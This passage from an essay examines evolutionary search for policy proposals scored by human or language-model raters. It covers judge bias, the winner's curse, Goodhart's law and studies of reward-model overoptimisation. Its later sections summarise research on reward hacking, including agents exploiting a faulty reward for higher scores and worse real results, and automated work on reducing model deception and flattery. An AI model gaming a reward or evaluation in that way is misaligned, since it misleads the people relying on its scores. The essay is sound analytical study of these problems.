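Here s is a proposal's quality. F is 1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. L is how much longer A is than B, in hundreds of words. O is 1 if the judging model wrote only A, −1 if it wrote only B, and 0 otherwise. The program estimates f, l and o from the votes. If l is 0.2 and A is 200 words longer than B, the judging model picks A about 60% of the time even when the proposals are equally good.

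The program should fit the same equation to human votes on the same pairs. If people also prefer the longer proposals by the same amount, the model is predicting this preference correctly and needs no adjustment. People may be wrong to prefer length, but that isn't an error in the rater model. The model's bias is only the difference between the two estimates, which the program can then subtract.

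Estimating a model's preference for its own text also requires human votes, because a model that picks its own proposals 65% of the time may be picking the better ones. This preference is most concerning in systems where one model does everything, as in RAND's experiment and the search by Barnett and colleagues. Using a different model as the judge may help less than expected. In Low and colleagues' data, the agents hosted elsewhere probably ran on a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as alike as those of the other agents. If models from different companies share the same default views, a jury of five models provides far fewer than five independent opinions.

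### Why accurate models fail on unusual proposals

A rater model learns from proposals people have judged, but the search then looks for new proposals that score higher. A test can easily miss this difference, as in the Brazilian study, where Gudiño and colleagues withheld some people from the training data but no proposals. The study had 8,719 choices among 67 proposals, so each proposal appeared about 130 times in the half used for training. The 77% accuracy therefore measures how well the model predicts new people's views on familiar proposals. A search needs accurate predictions about new proposals, though the voters may stay the same.

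Suppose people rate a basic road-safety plan at 2 points, and adding either the speed cameras funded from fines or the driving courses that replace fines raises the rating by 1 point. Adding both leaves it at 2, because the courses replace the fines that fund the cameras. A rater model that adds up the value of each idea predicts 4 points for the combination, while people would give it 2.

In a sample of 100 ordinary proposals, perhaps 5 contain both ideas. If the model is right about the other 95, its average error is only 0.1 points, so it would look accurate when checked on this sample. But the search favours proposals with a predicted rating of 4 points. After a few generations, all the leading proposals may combine cameras with courses, and the model overrates each of them by 2 points. Over-optimisation begins this way because recombination produces the proposals that the model overrates,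 and selection keeps them.

The same model also underrates some packages. If people have judged a lower speed limit and cameras only separately, its prediction will leave out the benefit of having both. The search may then discard a package that people would have rated highly, and later checks on the winners won't reveal the error.

A model becomes less useful as the population improves, even if its errors are no larger on new proposals. Suppose its predictions correlate at 0.8 with human ratings in the first generation. After several rounds of selection, the remaining proposals are all fairly good, and their predicted scores are only 30% as spread out. If the errors are as large as before, the correlation among these proposals falls to about 0.37. The model can still separate good proposals from terrible ones, but the search now depends on choosing between good ones.

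The remedy is to have people rate the proposals the search is currently producing, while it is still running. In the road-safety example, human ratings of the ten leading proposals would expose the problem. Ten more proposals drawn at random from the original sample would have only a 40% chance of including one that combines cameras with courses. The new ratings also provide a fair test of the model, as long as someone compares them with its predictions before adding them to the training data.

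Both DeepMind projects worked this way. The Habermas Machine's statement writer was trained in three rounds, each with new participants who rated the current version's statements. For Democratic AI, Koster and colleagues tested an early version of the rule on people and could use the new games to improve the virtual players. They note that the designer could produce payouts outside the human data, so the virtual players had to generalise beyond the games they had learned from. New games under the designer's rule show how people respond to such payouts.

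Some human votes, however, should go to proposals whose predicted ratings are low but uncertain, not just to the current leaders. Otherwise nobody will discover the good packages that the model underrates. Old judgements should also stay in the training data. Without them, the model may no longer predict the poor ratings that led the search to abandon an earlier kind of proposal, and the search may return to it.

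It can also help to wait before predicting ratings. When someone adds a new statement to a deliberation on Habermolt, the platform puts it in the middle of each agent's ranking until that agent next runs, rather than immediately guessing how absent users would rank it. A search could similarly give an unfamiliar proposal an average score and keep it in the population until a few people have read it.

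## What the search adds to human idea generation

Instead of running an evolutionary search, an institution could ask people for proposals and pick the best one. The search could improve on this in four ways. It could produce more proposals, raise their average quality, find a better best proposal, or join measures that nobody had put together. Each claim needs a different comparison:

| Possible gain | Comparison that would show it |
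|---|---|
| More ideas | Distinct proposals per hour of people's time, with and without the search |
| Better average | Blind ratings of the last generation and the first |
| Better best idea | The search's winner and the best of equally many proposals made without a search |
| New combinations | The final proposals and everything that people had already suggested |

Having more proposals improves the best one even without evolution. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 random proposals averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.5, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2. The best result from a search that makes 1,000 proposals should therefore be compared with the best of 1,000 proposals made without a search. Few studies make this comparison. The crowd experiments with chairs and oil spills mostly measured averages, and RHEA's three-expert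 example shows the search finding new combinations on a problem designed to contain them.

### Policy Synth against expert panels

In 2023, the developers of Policy Synth compared it with human experts on a real policy problem. A philanthropy wanted to know what it could fund to counter election subversion, meaning efforts to undermine American elections through sabotage and election denial. Experts met online and produced 14 recommendations for countering misuse of the legal system (such as baseless lawsuits and floods of freedom-of-information requests) and 13 for countering election-related violence.

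Citizens Foundation's *Smarter Crowdsourcing* (2024) identifies the philanthropy as Democracy Fund and says the software worked alongside the experts, while Bjarnason and colleagues say the two processes ran in parallel. The difference matters because agreement between the lists would mean little if either process had access to the other's ideas.

Policy Synth evolved 65 solutions to each problem over 15 generations. GPT-4 then estimated how much of each recommendation each solution covered, comparing 910 pairs for the legal problem and 845 for violence.

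| | Misuse of the legal system | Election violence |
|---|---|---|
| Expert recommendations | 14 | 13 |
| Fully covered by at least one solution | 8 | 10 |
| Pairs rated 100% | 132 | 64 |
| Pairs rated above 50% but below 100% | 94 | 277 |

Bjarnason and colleagues describe the 132 as solutions, but the legal problem had only 65 solutions. The figure must be a count of matches between solutions and recommendations, so a solution that covers three recommendations is counted three times. On average, each solution fully covered about two of the 14 recommendations.

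The rating method probably explains part of this. GPT-4 was told that it "is fine" if a solution does more than the recommendation requires, so a bundle of measures can match several recommendations without penalty. Some ratings also look generous. One recommendation was to encourage bodies with disciplinary authority to act against lawyers who bring malicious cases. GPT-4 gave 100% to a proposal to lobby for new laws against such cases, which never mentions a disciplinary body. Vague recommendations are also easy to match, and 23 solutions fully covered the advice to involve key stakeholders.

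Having many solutions also helps. If each solution had only a 3% chance of fully covering a given recommendation, 65 independent solutions would have an 86% chance of including at least one that did.

No solution fully covered the other nine recommendations. Six of them concerned the legal system:

- teaching professional responsibility better in legal education
- research on how courts can deal with malicious cases
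- research on the side effects of changing freedom-of-information law
- helping election offices publish more information before anyone requests it
- helping those offices answer requests faster
- improving their administration and filling gaps in their funding

The three on violence were long-term data on threats and attitudes, research on messages that counter anti-democratic ideas, and legal changes such as better protection of officials' personal data.

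For eight of the experts' nine recommendations, at least one Policy Synth solution covered more than half of the content. The exception was the recommendation for research on freedom-of-information law, where the experts worried about public access to information. One of Policy Synth's published solutions is to lobby for laws that shield election officials from "excessive" requests, but its list lacks the experts' warning about this kind of law.

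Policy Synth also produced ideas that were not on the experts' final lists, including a legal defence fund for officials, mental health support for election workers, and location data in mobile alerts about threats. But the experts may have thought of these ideas and dropped them. Policy Synth also takes its first solutions from web pages, so somebody may well have published these ideas before. The alerts with location data look most like a new combination, though a small one. Nobody rated these ideas, so their value is unknown.

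Bjarnason and colleagues call the comparison a pilot rather than a robust scientific experiment. They acknowledge that language models have significant shortcomings in complex comparisons, and that counting similar statements can miss the value of dissimilar ones. They planned a further experiment with human reviewers.

Overlap with experts doesn't measure quality. If the search had found 65 proposals that were all different from the experts' and better, it would have scored zero. The study also had no comparison run without evolution. The web solutions might have covered just as many recommendations before any evolution, and checking 65 of them for each problem would have taken only 1,755 more ratings by GPT-4.

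The comparison is decent evidence for the first gain, more ideas. Software can produce a long list that, at least by GPT-4's lenient standard, includes most of what a panel recommends. A ministry could give such a list to its experts before they meet, so they could spend their two hours on what is missing or wrong. According to *Policy Synth*, a short account by The GovLab, which co-wrote the study, the main benefit is that ideas become implementable proposals faster. The Citizens Foundation likewise reports that research that would have taken months took weeks. This is plausible, but neither account gives timings for the two processes.

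### Ideas rated on paper and then tried

Trying out 130 election policies would take years. Research ideas are much easier to test, and three Stanford researchers have followed a set of them from first rating to finished project.

The first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed those ideas alongside a language model's without knowing which were which. The reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

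The model's ideas came from a search without recombination. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system looked up relevant papers, generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which pairs contestants with similar records. This is close to generating many ideas and keeping the best, the simplest alternative to evolution.

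For the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 experts reviewed the projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10:

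| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas at first scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but ended up lower. The main result is that their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The human ideas' final lead is less certain, because it is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but not if each idea counts once. Counting each idea once is safer, since four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent.

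The correlations are more worrying for anyone who wants to evolve proposals by rating, because in most cases an idea's score before the project was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards. For the model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so a search that selected the ideas rated most exciting beforehand would have tended to keep those rated less exciting afterwards.

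In some cases, reviewers had liked a part of the idea that was never carried out. One of the model's ideas was a method for making a language model's answers fit different cultures, with native speakers and cultural experts rating the results. A reviewer called this human evaluation a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six of the model's ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, while none of the human ideas did. A policy proposal can similarly gain votes by including 200 inspectors when the budget pays for only 20.

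But the result stays the same without those six ideas. The larger cause seems to be that reviewers often assumed an untested idea would work and said little about missing comparisons, cost or how widely the method would apply. They noticed these problems once they saw results.

The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old, and all the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models. Newer models may propose fewer ideas that are too expensive to carry out. A newer model would help less with the judging, because experts had trouble predicting how well an idea would do from reading about it, and people who judge policy proposals also work from a text.

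Research ideas resemble policies in that both combine familiar parts and both look better before anyone has to make them work. But one person could carry out a research idea in about a hundred hours, and the computer being studied would not resist. A policy needs many people to cooperate, and some will change their behaviour to avoid it, which could make the gap between rating and outcome larger for policies. But many policy proposals have already been tried somewhere, and judges who know how they went don't have to guess. Novelty also counts in favour of a research idea but is no advantage in itself for a policy. The size of the gap for research ideas therefore doesn't carry over to policy proposals, though it would be surprising if they had no gap at all.

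### Searches that learn from outcomes

If ratings are a poor guide, a search might do better with measured results as its fitness. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that works this way. A language model proposes ideas for training another model, writes the code and runs the experiments. In each later round, some new ideas combine the strengths of ideas that beat the starting point, and the others are meant to be completely different from earlier ideas. The split starts out even, and the share that builds on successes then grows.

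They also compared the search with best-of-N, a simple method that keeps generating fresh ideas and picks the best one. Most of the other studies leave out this comparison. The task was to train a small language model quickly, and each method had a budget of 80 ideas per round. The two methods began at about the same level, and the search was clearly ahead from the next round on. This is the most direct evidence that the search improves the best idea found, although it covers only three rounds with one model (GPT-5) on one task.

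The full search ran for up to ten rounds on two tasks:

| | Starting point | Best of the search | Best human solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on maths problems after further training | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Minutes to train a small language model | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

On the maths task, the human solution came from a student in a Stanford course. On the other task, the human solution came from a public leaderboard and was more than nine times as fast as the search's. So a search can improve a lot on its starting point and still be far behind what people have achieved. Two of the three models also stopped improving early, and one of those two found the best maths method in round 2 of its search.

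The best solution to the training-time task combined several changes to the model's architecture with tuned settings and an averaging technique. This is some evidence for the fourth gain, useful combinations, though Si and colleagues don't show that the combination was new.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which trains the model to write more of the kind of ideas that score well. The average idea improved but the best one did not, because the model converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. A ministry that will adopt one proposal should care about the best idea, and measuring only the average would have made the training look like a success.

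### Automated researchers and 28 people

A larger comparison with people appeared in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of AI agents to look for training methods that make a language model less likely to deceive, flatter or otherwise misbehave. Five agents worked on each kind of misbehavior for up to 48 hours, sharing results on a forum where they could extend one another's code. The process has much in common with an evolutionary search, though it has no fixed crossover step.

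Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. According to Anthropic, the AI company where two of the three authors work or hold fellowships, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for the human ideas.

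Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, which is a big handicap. Some human ideas scored zero only because they damaged the model's general abilities, which the people might have fixed after seeing one result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Luck can't explain all of it, though, because the top method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

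The study is better evidence that repeated testing beats a single attempt than that models have better ideas than people. A fairer trial would give the researchers the same feedback for the same 48 hours. That would be expensive, since Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, compared with about $4 for an agent.

Another experiment tested whether human ideas make better starting points. Thirty runs each started from one of the human ideas, and thirty others chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

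This seems to contradict RHEA, where the experts' rules were a much better start than random networks. But Chen and colleagues' agents began every run with a review of the published literature, so even the runs without a human idea drew on a lot of human knowledge. In a test on flattery, removing the review cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, and removing the forum cut it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so these differences are only suggestive. The two studies are consistent if people's knowledge matters but one more idea from a person adds little to a good library. For policy, invited experts would then be most valuable where little has been published, such as on how a particular town enforces its parking rules.

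### Ideas that resemble one another

A search needs proposals that differ from one another, but language models generate fewer distinct ideas than the total count suggests. In their 2024 study, Si, Yang and Hashimoto list a lack of diversity as an open problem with their system.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) measured how narrow the range of ideas is. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, they collected 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works behind each one. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked each model to propose a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then sorted all the ideas, including its own, into seven categories for why the research was needed and seven for how it would proceed.

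The need to connect separate pieces of existing work was the reason for 12.1% of the human ideas and, depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of the ideas from the nine models. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas.

They summarise the spread with normalised entropy. If p₁ to p₇ are the shares of the seven categories,

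H = −(p₁ log p₁ + ... + p₇ log p₇) / log 7

H is 1 if all the categories are equally common and 0 if every idea belongs to the same one. If half the ideas are in one category and the others are spread evenly over the remaining six, H is about 0.82. For the reasons behind the research, the human ideas scored 0.93 and the models' ideas scored between 0.55 and 0.76.

Using several models may help less than it seems. For the same set of earlier works, ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were more similar to each other (0.83 on average, where 1 means practically the same content) than to the human idea (0.72 and 0.78, respectively). Letting a model reason for longer made things worse, raising the share of bridging ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

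There are two reasons to discount these results somewhat. The human ideas came from thousands of authors, while each model is a single source, and one researcher's ideas would probably also look narrow beside those of a whole field. The prompt also told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which encourages them to propose connections between papers. Chen, Zhao and Cohan tried other wordings, but the models still tended to propose such connections. They also gave two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts, but this didn't bring the models' ideas any closer to the human range.

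The ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered a narrow range, but individually they were, on average, slightly more specific than the human ones and contained less boilerplate. The lack of variety appears only when someone reads many of them together, as the judges in a policy search must do.

The step that the two models overused most was to "integrate" things, which appeared in 34.2% of their ideas compared with 2.35% of people's. Crossover prompts a model to do exactly this. People were about ten times as likely to "replace" a part (9.13% compared with 0.92%), which is closer to what the Kyoto students did when they answered a criticism. If a language model makes the new proposals, a designer may get more variety by prompting it to replace or remove a component than by using more crossover.

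The election solutions, which address a social problem, were similarly concentrated. GPT-4 rated 45 of the 65 solutions to the misuse of the legal system as fully covering the same recommendation, which was to build capacity and fund legal advocacy to better protect election offices from malicious lawsuits. The solutions had been through 15 generations of selection, so the repetition could come from the model's habits, the voters' preferences or descent from one popular solution. Whatever the cause, a panel that read all 65 would have seen that recommendation repeatedly.

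Convergence is less of a problem when a search can measure its results. The agents in the automated research study also converged, and 98% of their methods against flattery used the same basic technique. But a wider range of ideas did not correlate with better results, and on some faults the agents switched techniques once another one scored higher. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner accepted only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently novel, the two winning methods did at least as well on the benchmarks used in the search. In a separate test of behaviour in conversation, one did much better than the usual method and the other did worse. Policy searches rarely get feedback this good, so they have more reason to keep a variety of proposals from the start.

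### What recombination and ranking can't supply

Crossover rearranges what is already in the population of proposals. If no proposal mentions that the school by a dangerous junction closed last year, no combination of them will mention it. A language model can add facts from its training or from the web, but not facts that nobody has written down. A judge who knows about the school can vote against a proposal for cameras at the junction, but a vote for "One" or "Two" doesn't record the reason, so the next generation may include the same mistake.

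According to the Citizens Foundation, the panels in the election comparison included election officials, and three of the recommendations that Policy Synth missed concern the daily work and resources of election offices. People who work in these offices know where requests pile up. This fits the view that experts are most useful for practical details, but the evidence is weak because these problems have surely appeared in print somewhere.

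Ranking also produces no evidence that a policy works. Policy Synth's web search for evidence is useful, but the toolkit displays the claims it finds under the heading "Evidence Collected (unproven)". If nobody has studied a measure, more votes will only give a more precise estimate of what the voters expect.

Defenders of the method can reply that a search can do more than recombine and rank proposals. People can interview election office staff between generations and add what they learn to the proposals. Researchers can test the leading proposals and use the results as fitness, as Si and colleagues did with training methods. *EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that ranks ideas in an Elo tournament, runs experiments on the winner, and records failed directions for later searches to consult. A policy search could keep the same kind of record, so that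 a measure that failed in one city isn't proposed again under a new name.

I think this reply is right about local facts and evidence, but policy trials are slow. Suppose 40 similar districts each have about 100 road accidents a year. A transport ministry tries four proposals in eight districts each and leaves the last eight unchanged. If the proposals had no effect, each group would have about 800 accidents in a year. If these counts vary only by chance, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 40, so a proposal that prevents 10% of accidents, or 80, would be just about detectable after a year. In that year, the ministry would test only four proposals, and 15 generations of such trials would take 15 years. Si and colleagues could run 80 experiments of 25 minutes each in a single round.

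Trials are therefore more practical for testing the last few proposals, or for occasionally correcting an outcome predictor, than for scoring every generation. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues suggest training models on the results of past projects to predict which ideas will work. This would make feedback faster, but the search would again depend on predictions, and a policy version would need results from a large collection of trials.

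More research can't give a proposal the consent of the people it would affect. Someone who prefers proposal A to proposal B has not agreed to live under A, and many of the people A would affect may never have voted in the search. A referendum or a vote in parliament could authorise the final proposal, but it could also authorise one that a civil servant wrote without the search.

Someone outside the search also has to take responsibility for adopting a proposal. A family tree can show a proposal's parents and the votes that kept it in the search, but none of those voters decided to put it into practice. In the election project, the recommendations went to Democracy Fund to support its decisions on grants, so the fund had to answer for where the money went. A minister who adopts an evolved proposal likewise has to answer to the people it affects, and its having the highest Elo rating would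 be a poor justification to someone who lost their bus route.

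## Why the top-rated proposal is usually overrated

The top-rated proposal in a search usually has a higher rating than it deserves, even if every judge is honest and careful. Some judges are generous and others misread a sentence, so the winner is likely to be both good and lucky. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

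### Half quality, half luck

Let a proposal's rating R be its quality plus an error:

R = Q + E

Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. R therefore has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 ratings averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55.

Since Q and E have the same distribution, each makes up half of any given total on average. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.77, and the other 1.77 of its expected total is luck. The search also tends to miss the best proposal, which has an expected quality of 2.51.

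If k people rate each proposal independently and the program averages their ratings, the variance of the error falls to 1/k. Quality then makes up k/(k + 1) of the variance in ratings, and the winner's expected quality is that same fraction of its rating.

| Proposals | Raters per proposal | Winner's rating | Winner's quality | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
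| 1,000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 100 | 4 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.63 | 2.39 | 0.24 |

Adding either proposals or raters makes the winner better, but adding proposals also makes it more overrated, while adding raters makes it less so. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, the winner's expected quality is 2.29 if 1,000 proposals are rated once each, 2.51 if 200 are rated five times each, and 1.53 if ten are rated 100 times each.

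In this simple model, the top-rated proposal is still the best choice among the proposals, because a higher rating always means a higher expected quality. The harm comes from treating the rating itself as the expected quality. Suppose long experience shows that the existing policy has a quality of 2. A winner rated 3.55 has an expected quality of only 1.77, so replacing the existing policy with it would lower expected quality.

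### How many raters are enough?

The share of the variance that comes from quality is called the reliability of the ratings. If one rater has a reliability of ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

ρ(k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

One rater has a reliability of 0.5 in the example above, but the people who rated stories about AI harms for Barnett and colleagues had an average reliability of 0.07. At that level, the combined reliability of seven raters is 0.49/1.42, or about 0.35, and it takes about 53 raters to reach 0.8. If such raters chose among 100 proposals, the winner's expected quality would be 0.66 with one rater per proposal, 1.47 with seven and 2.24 with 53. For a population of 200, 53 raters per proposal means 10,600 ratings per generation.

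These numbers are only an illustration, because Barnett and colleagues report an "inter-rater reliability score" without naming the coefficient. The formula applies if 0.07 describes a single rater, as some versions of the intraclass correlation do. If it describes the average of seven raters instead, reaching 0.8 would take about 370 people. The score also ranged from 0.03 to 0.19. If those are single-rater scores, reaching 0.8 would take 129 raters at the low end and 17 at the high end.

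Reliability depends on the proposals as well as the raters. All the stories describe harms, and in the 2024 study Barnett and colleagues found that the original versions had an average severity of 3.66 out of 5, so the real differences between them may have been small. Human raters, like a rater model, become less useful once selection has made the proposals more alike. If the spread of quality halves and the errors don't shrink, the reliability of one rater falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and it takes four raters to get back to 0.5. A search with a fixed number of ratings should therefore save more for the later generations.

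The formula also assumes that raters make independent errors. If every rater overlooks the cost of free bus travel, the ratings will still look very reliable, because reliability measures how much raters agree, not whether they are right.

### Four ways for a score to fail

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants.

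The regressional variant of Goodhart's law is the winner's curse. For example, a plan to rebuild one junction may win because three of its raters happened to have near misses there. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to handle, since anyone who knows how noisy the ratings are can correct for it.

In the extremal variant, the score works for ordinary proposals but fails for extreme ones. Say the first proposals contain speeding fines between €50 and €200, and raters learn that higher fines make roads safer. Let x be the fine in hundreds of euros. The score is 2x, but the real benefit is 2x − 0.25x², because courts become reluctant to impose very high fines. For a fine of €100, the score is 2, close to the real benefit of 1.75. If each generation raises the fine, the error grows. The real benefit peaks at 4 when the fine is €400, and by €800 it has fallen to zero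 while the score has risen to 16.

The causal variant occurs when the score is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Schools where more pupils have library cards may have better readers, mostly because keen readers ask for cards. A proposal to give every pupil a card would then score very well with a model that counts cards, but reading would stay the same.

The adversarial variant requires someone who has a different goal and knows how the scoring works. A manufacturer of speed cameras, for instance, could have its staff vote for every proposal that involves cameras. The other three variants can occur even when everyone is sincere.

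Adding more raters helps against the regressional variant, but not against an extremal or causal error that all the raters share. One way to tell which kind of error a search has is to check how real quality changes as the score rises. Independent, normally distributed noise makes quality rise more slowly than the score but never makes it fall, so if fresh judgements show quality falling, something other than that noise must be the cause.

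### Rare but enormous errors

Noise can also distort the ranking more when it isn't normally distributed. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 has a huge error in its favour, such as a misplaced decimal point in a cost estimate, and all the other ratings are exactly right. These errors vary so much in size that the proposal with the largest one wins, whatever its quality.

| Proposals | Chance of at least one huge error | Winner's expected quality |
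|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Going from 10 proposals to 100 helps, but the winner of 10,000 is on average no better than a proposal picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. If the errors' tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the expected quality of the proposals that meet a required rating falls back to the average of all proposals as that rating rises.

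Suppose a proposal's rating of 10 is the sum of its quality and the judges' error. If quality and error are both normal with the same spread, the most likely explanation is 5 points of each, because two fairly unusual values are more probable than one extraordinary value. If errors are heavy-tailed, a single error of about 10 is much more likely, and the high rating then doesn't reflect quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes an even worse case, in which the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. This happens when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

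Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, stricter selection keeps improving the result as long as better proposals exist. They tested two reward models (rater models used to train language models) and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. But they warn that the errors are probably not independent of quality.

Human ratings should be fairly safe from this problem. A rating on a five-point scale can't be off by more than four points, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents the catastrophe. Outcome predictors are more exposed. If a model compounds economic growth over 30 years and its error in the growth rate is normally distributed, the error in the final result is heavy-tailed. Dividing benefits by costs is also risky, because the ratio becomes enormous if a cost is wrongly estimated to be near zero.

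### Measuring the rise and fall

Finding the point at which a search starts to do harm would take a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised answers against a small model and scored the results with the gold model.

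They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, with the n answers coming from a language model. To measure how far each method had moved from the original answers, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score G follows these curves:

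Best-of-n: G = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β log d)

The first term is the early gain, and the second is the loss that eventually overtakes it. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches a gold score of 0.90 with 10 answers and 1.18 with 100. The score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it still fitted. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards.

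The predicted score kept rising after the gold score had started to fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, because ordinary noise can't produce it. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A policy search that fits its rater model to 1,000 votes could easily have the same problem, although newer models may need less data.

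They also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the score of a model that moves too far from its starting point. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and did not improve that score for a given distance from the starting point.

The experiment measures disagreement between two models. If the gold model shares a mistake with the people it learned from, optimising for that mistake counts as success. The real problem could therefore be larger than these curves show.

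### What later work changed

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across different training methods and model sizes. It adds that judges with more reasoning capacity aren't necessarily harder to exploit.

It is less clear whether a more capable searcher makes over-optimisation worse. Gao and colleagues found little difference between writing models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports other experiments in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one, but also experiments in which more capable agents often exploited a faulty reward, getting higher scores and worse real results. Comparing two model sizes is not enough to settle the question for a policy search that uses a much stronger model.

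The main addition in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) concerns the amount of human data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no simple law. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, even when random noise had reversed about a third of the comparisons.

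They also derive an upper limit on the gain in quality, measured in standard deviations. In the most favourable case, where every comparison is relevant, the limit is

√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2M)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence. If K isn't the constraint, 1,000 votes allow a gain of at most 3.9 and 15,000 votes at most 4.5. Fifteen times as many votes thus raise the ceiling by about a sixth. The formula also shows that searching further is pointless once K exceeds the logarithm, because the votes don't contain enough information to guide the search.

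This limit doesn't directly apply to an evolutionary search, because Aouad and colleagues assume that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about another and that the program chooses all the pairs in advance. In an evolutionary search, children resemble their parents, and earlier votes help produce the proposals that people vote on later. The researchers list this kind of adaptive voting and tests with real people as future work.

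### From one selection to many generations

Best-of-n selects once, while an evolutionary search selects in every generation. What happens to an error then depends on whether children inherit it.

A proposal's children don't inherit the luck in its rating. If the program keeps the top 20 of 100 proposals on one rating each, the parents have an average rating of nearly 2 but an average quality of about 1. Their children may be just as good, but new raters will give them an average of only about 1, so recombination will seem to have made the proposals worse. In DarwinTunes, the music experiment with fewer than two ratings per loop, the new loops were less popular than their parents, and some of that drop may have come from luck in the parents' ratings.

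However, elitism can preserve a proposal that got a high rating by luck. If the program keeps the old rating, one overgenerous judge can keep that proposal at the top for the rest of the search. Collecting new ratings for the elites in every generation solves this. With three elites and ten raters each, this requires 30 ratings per generation.

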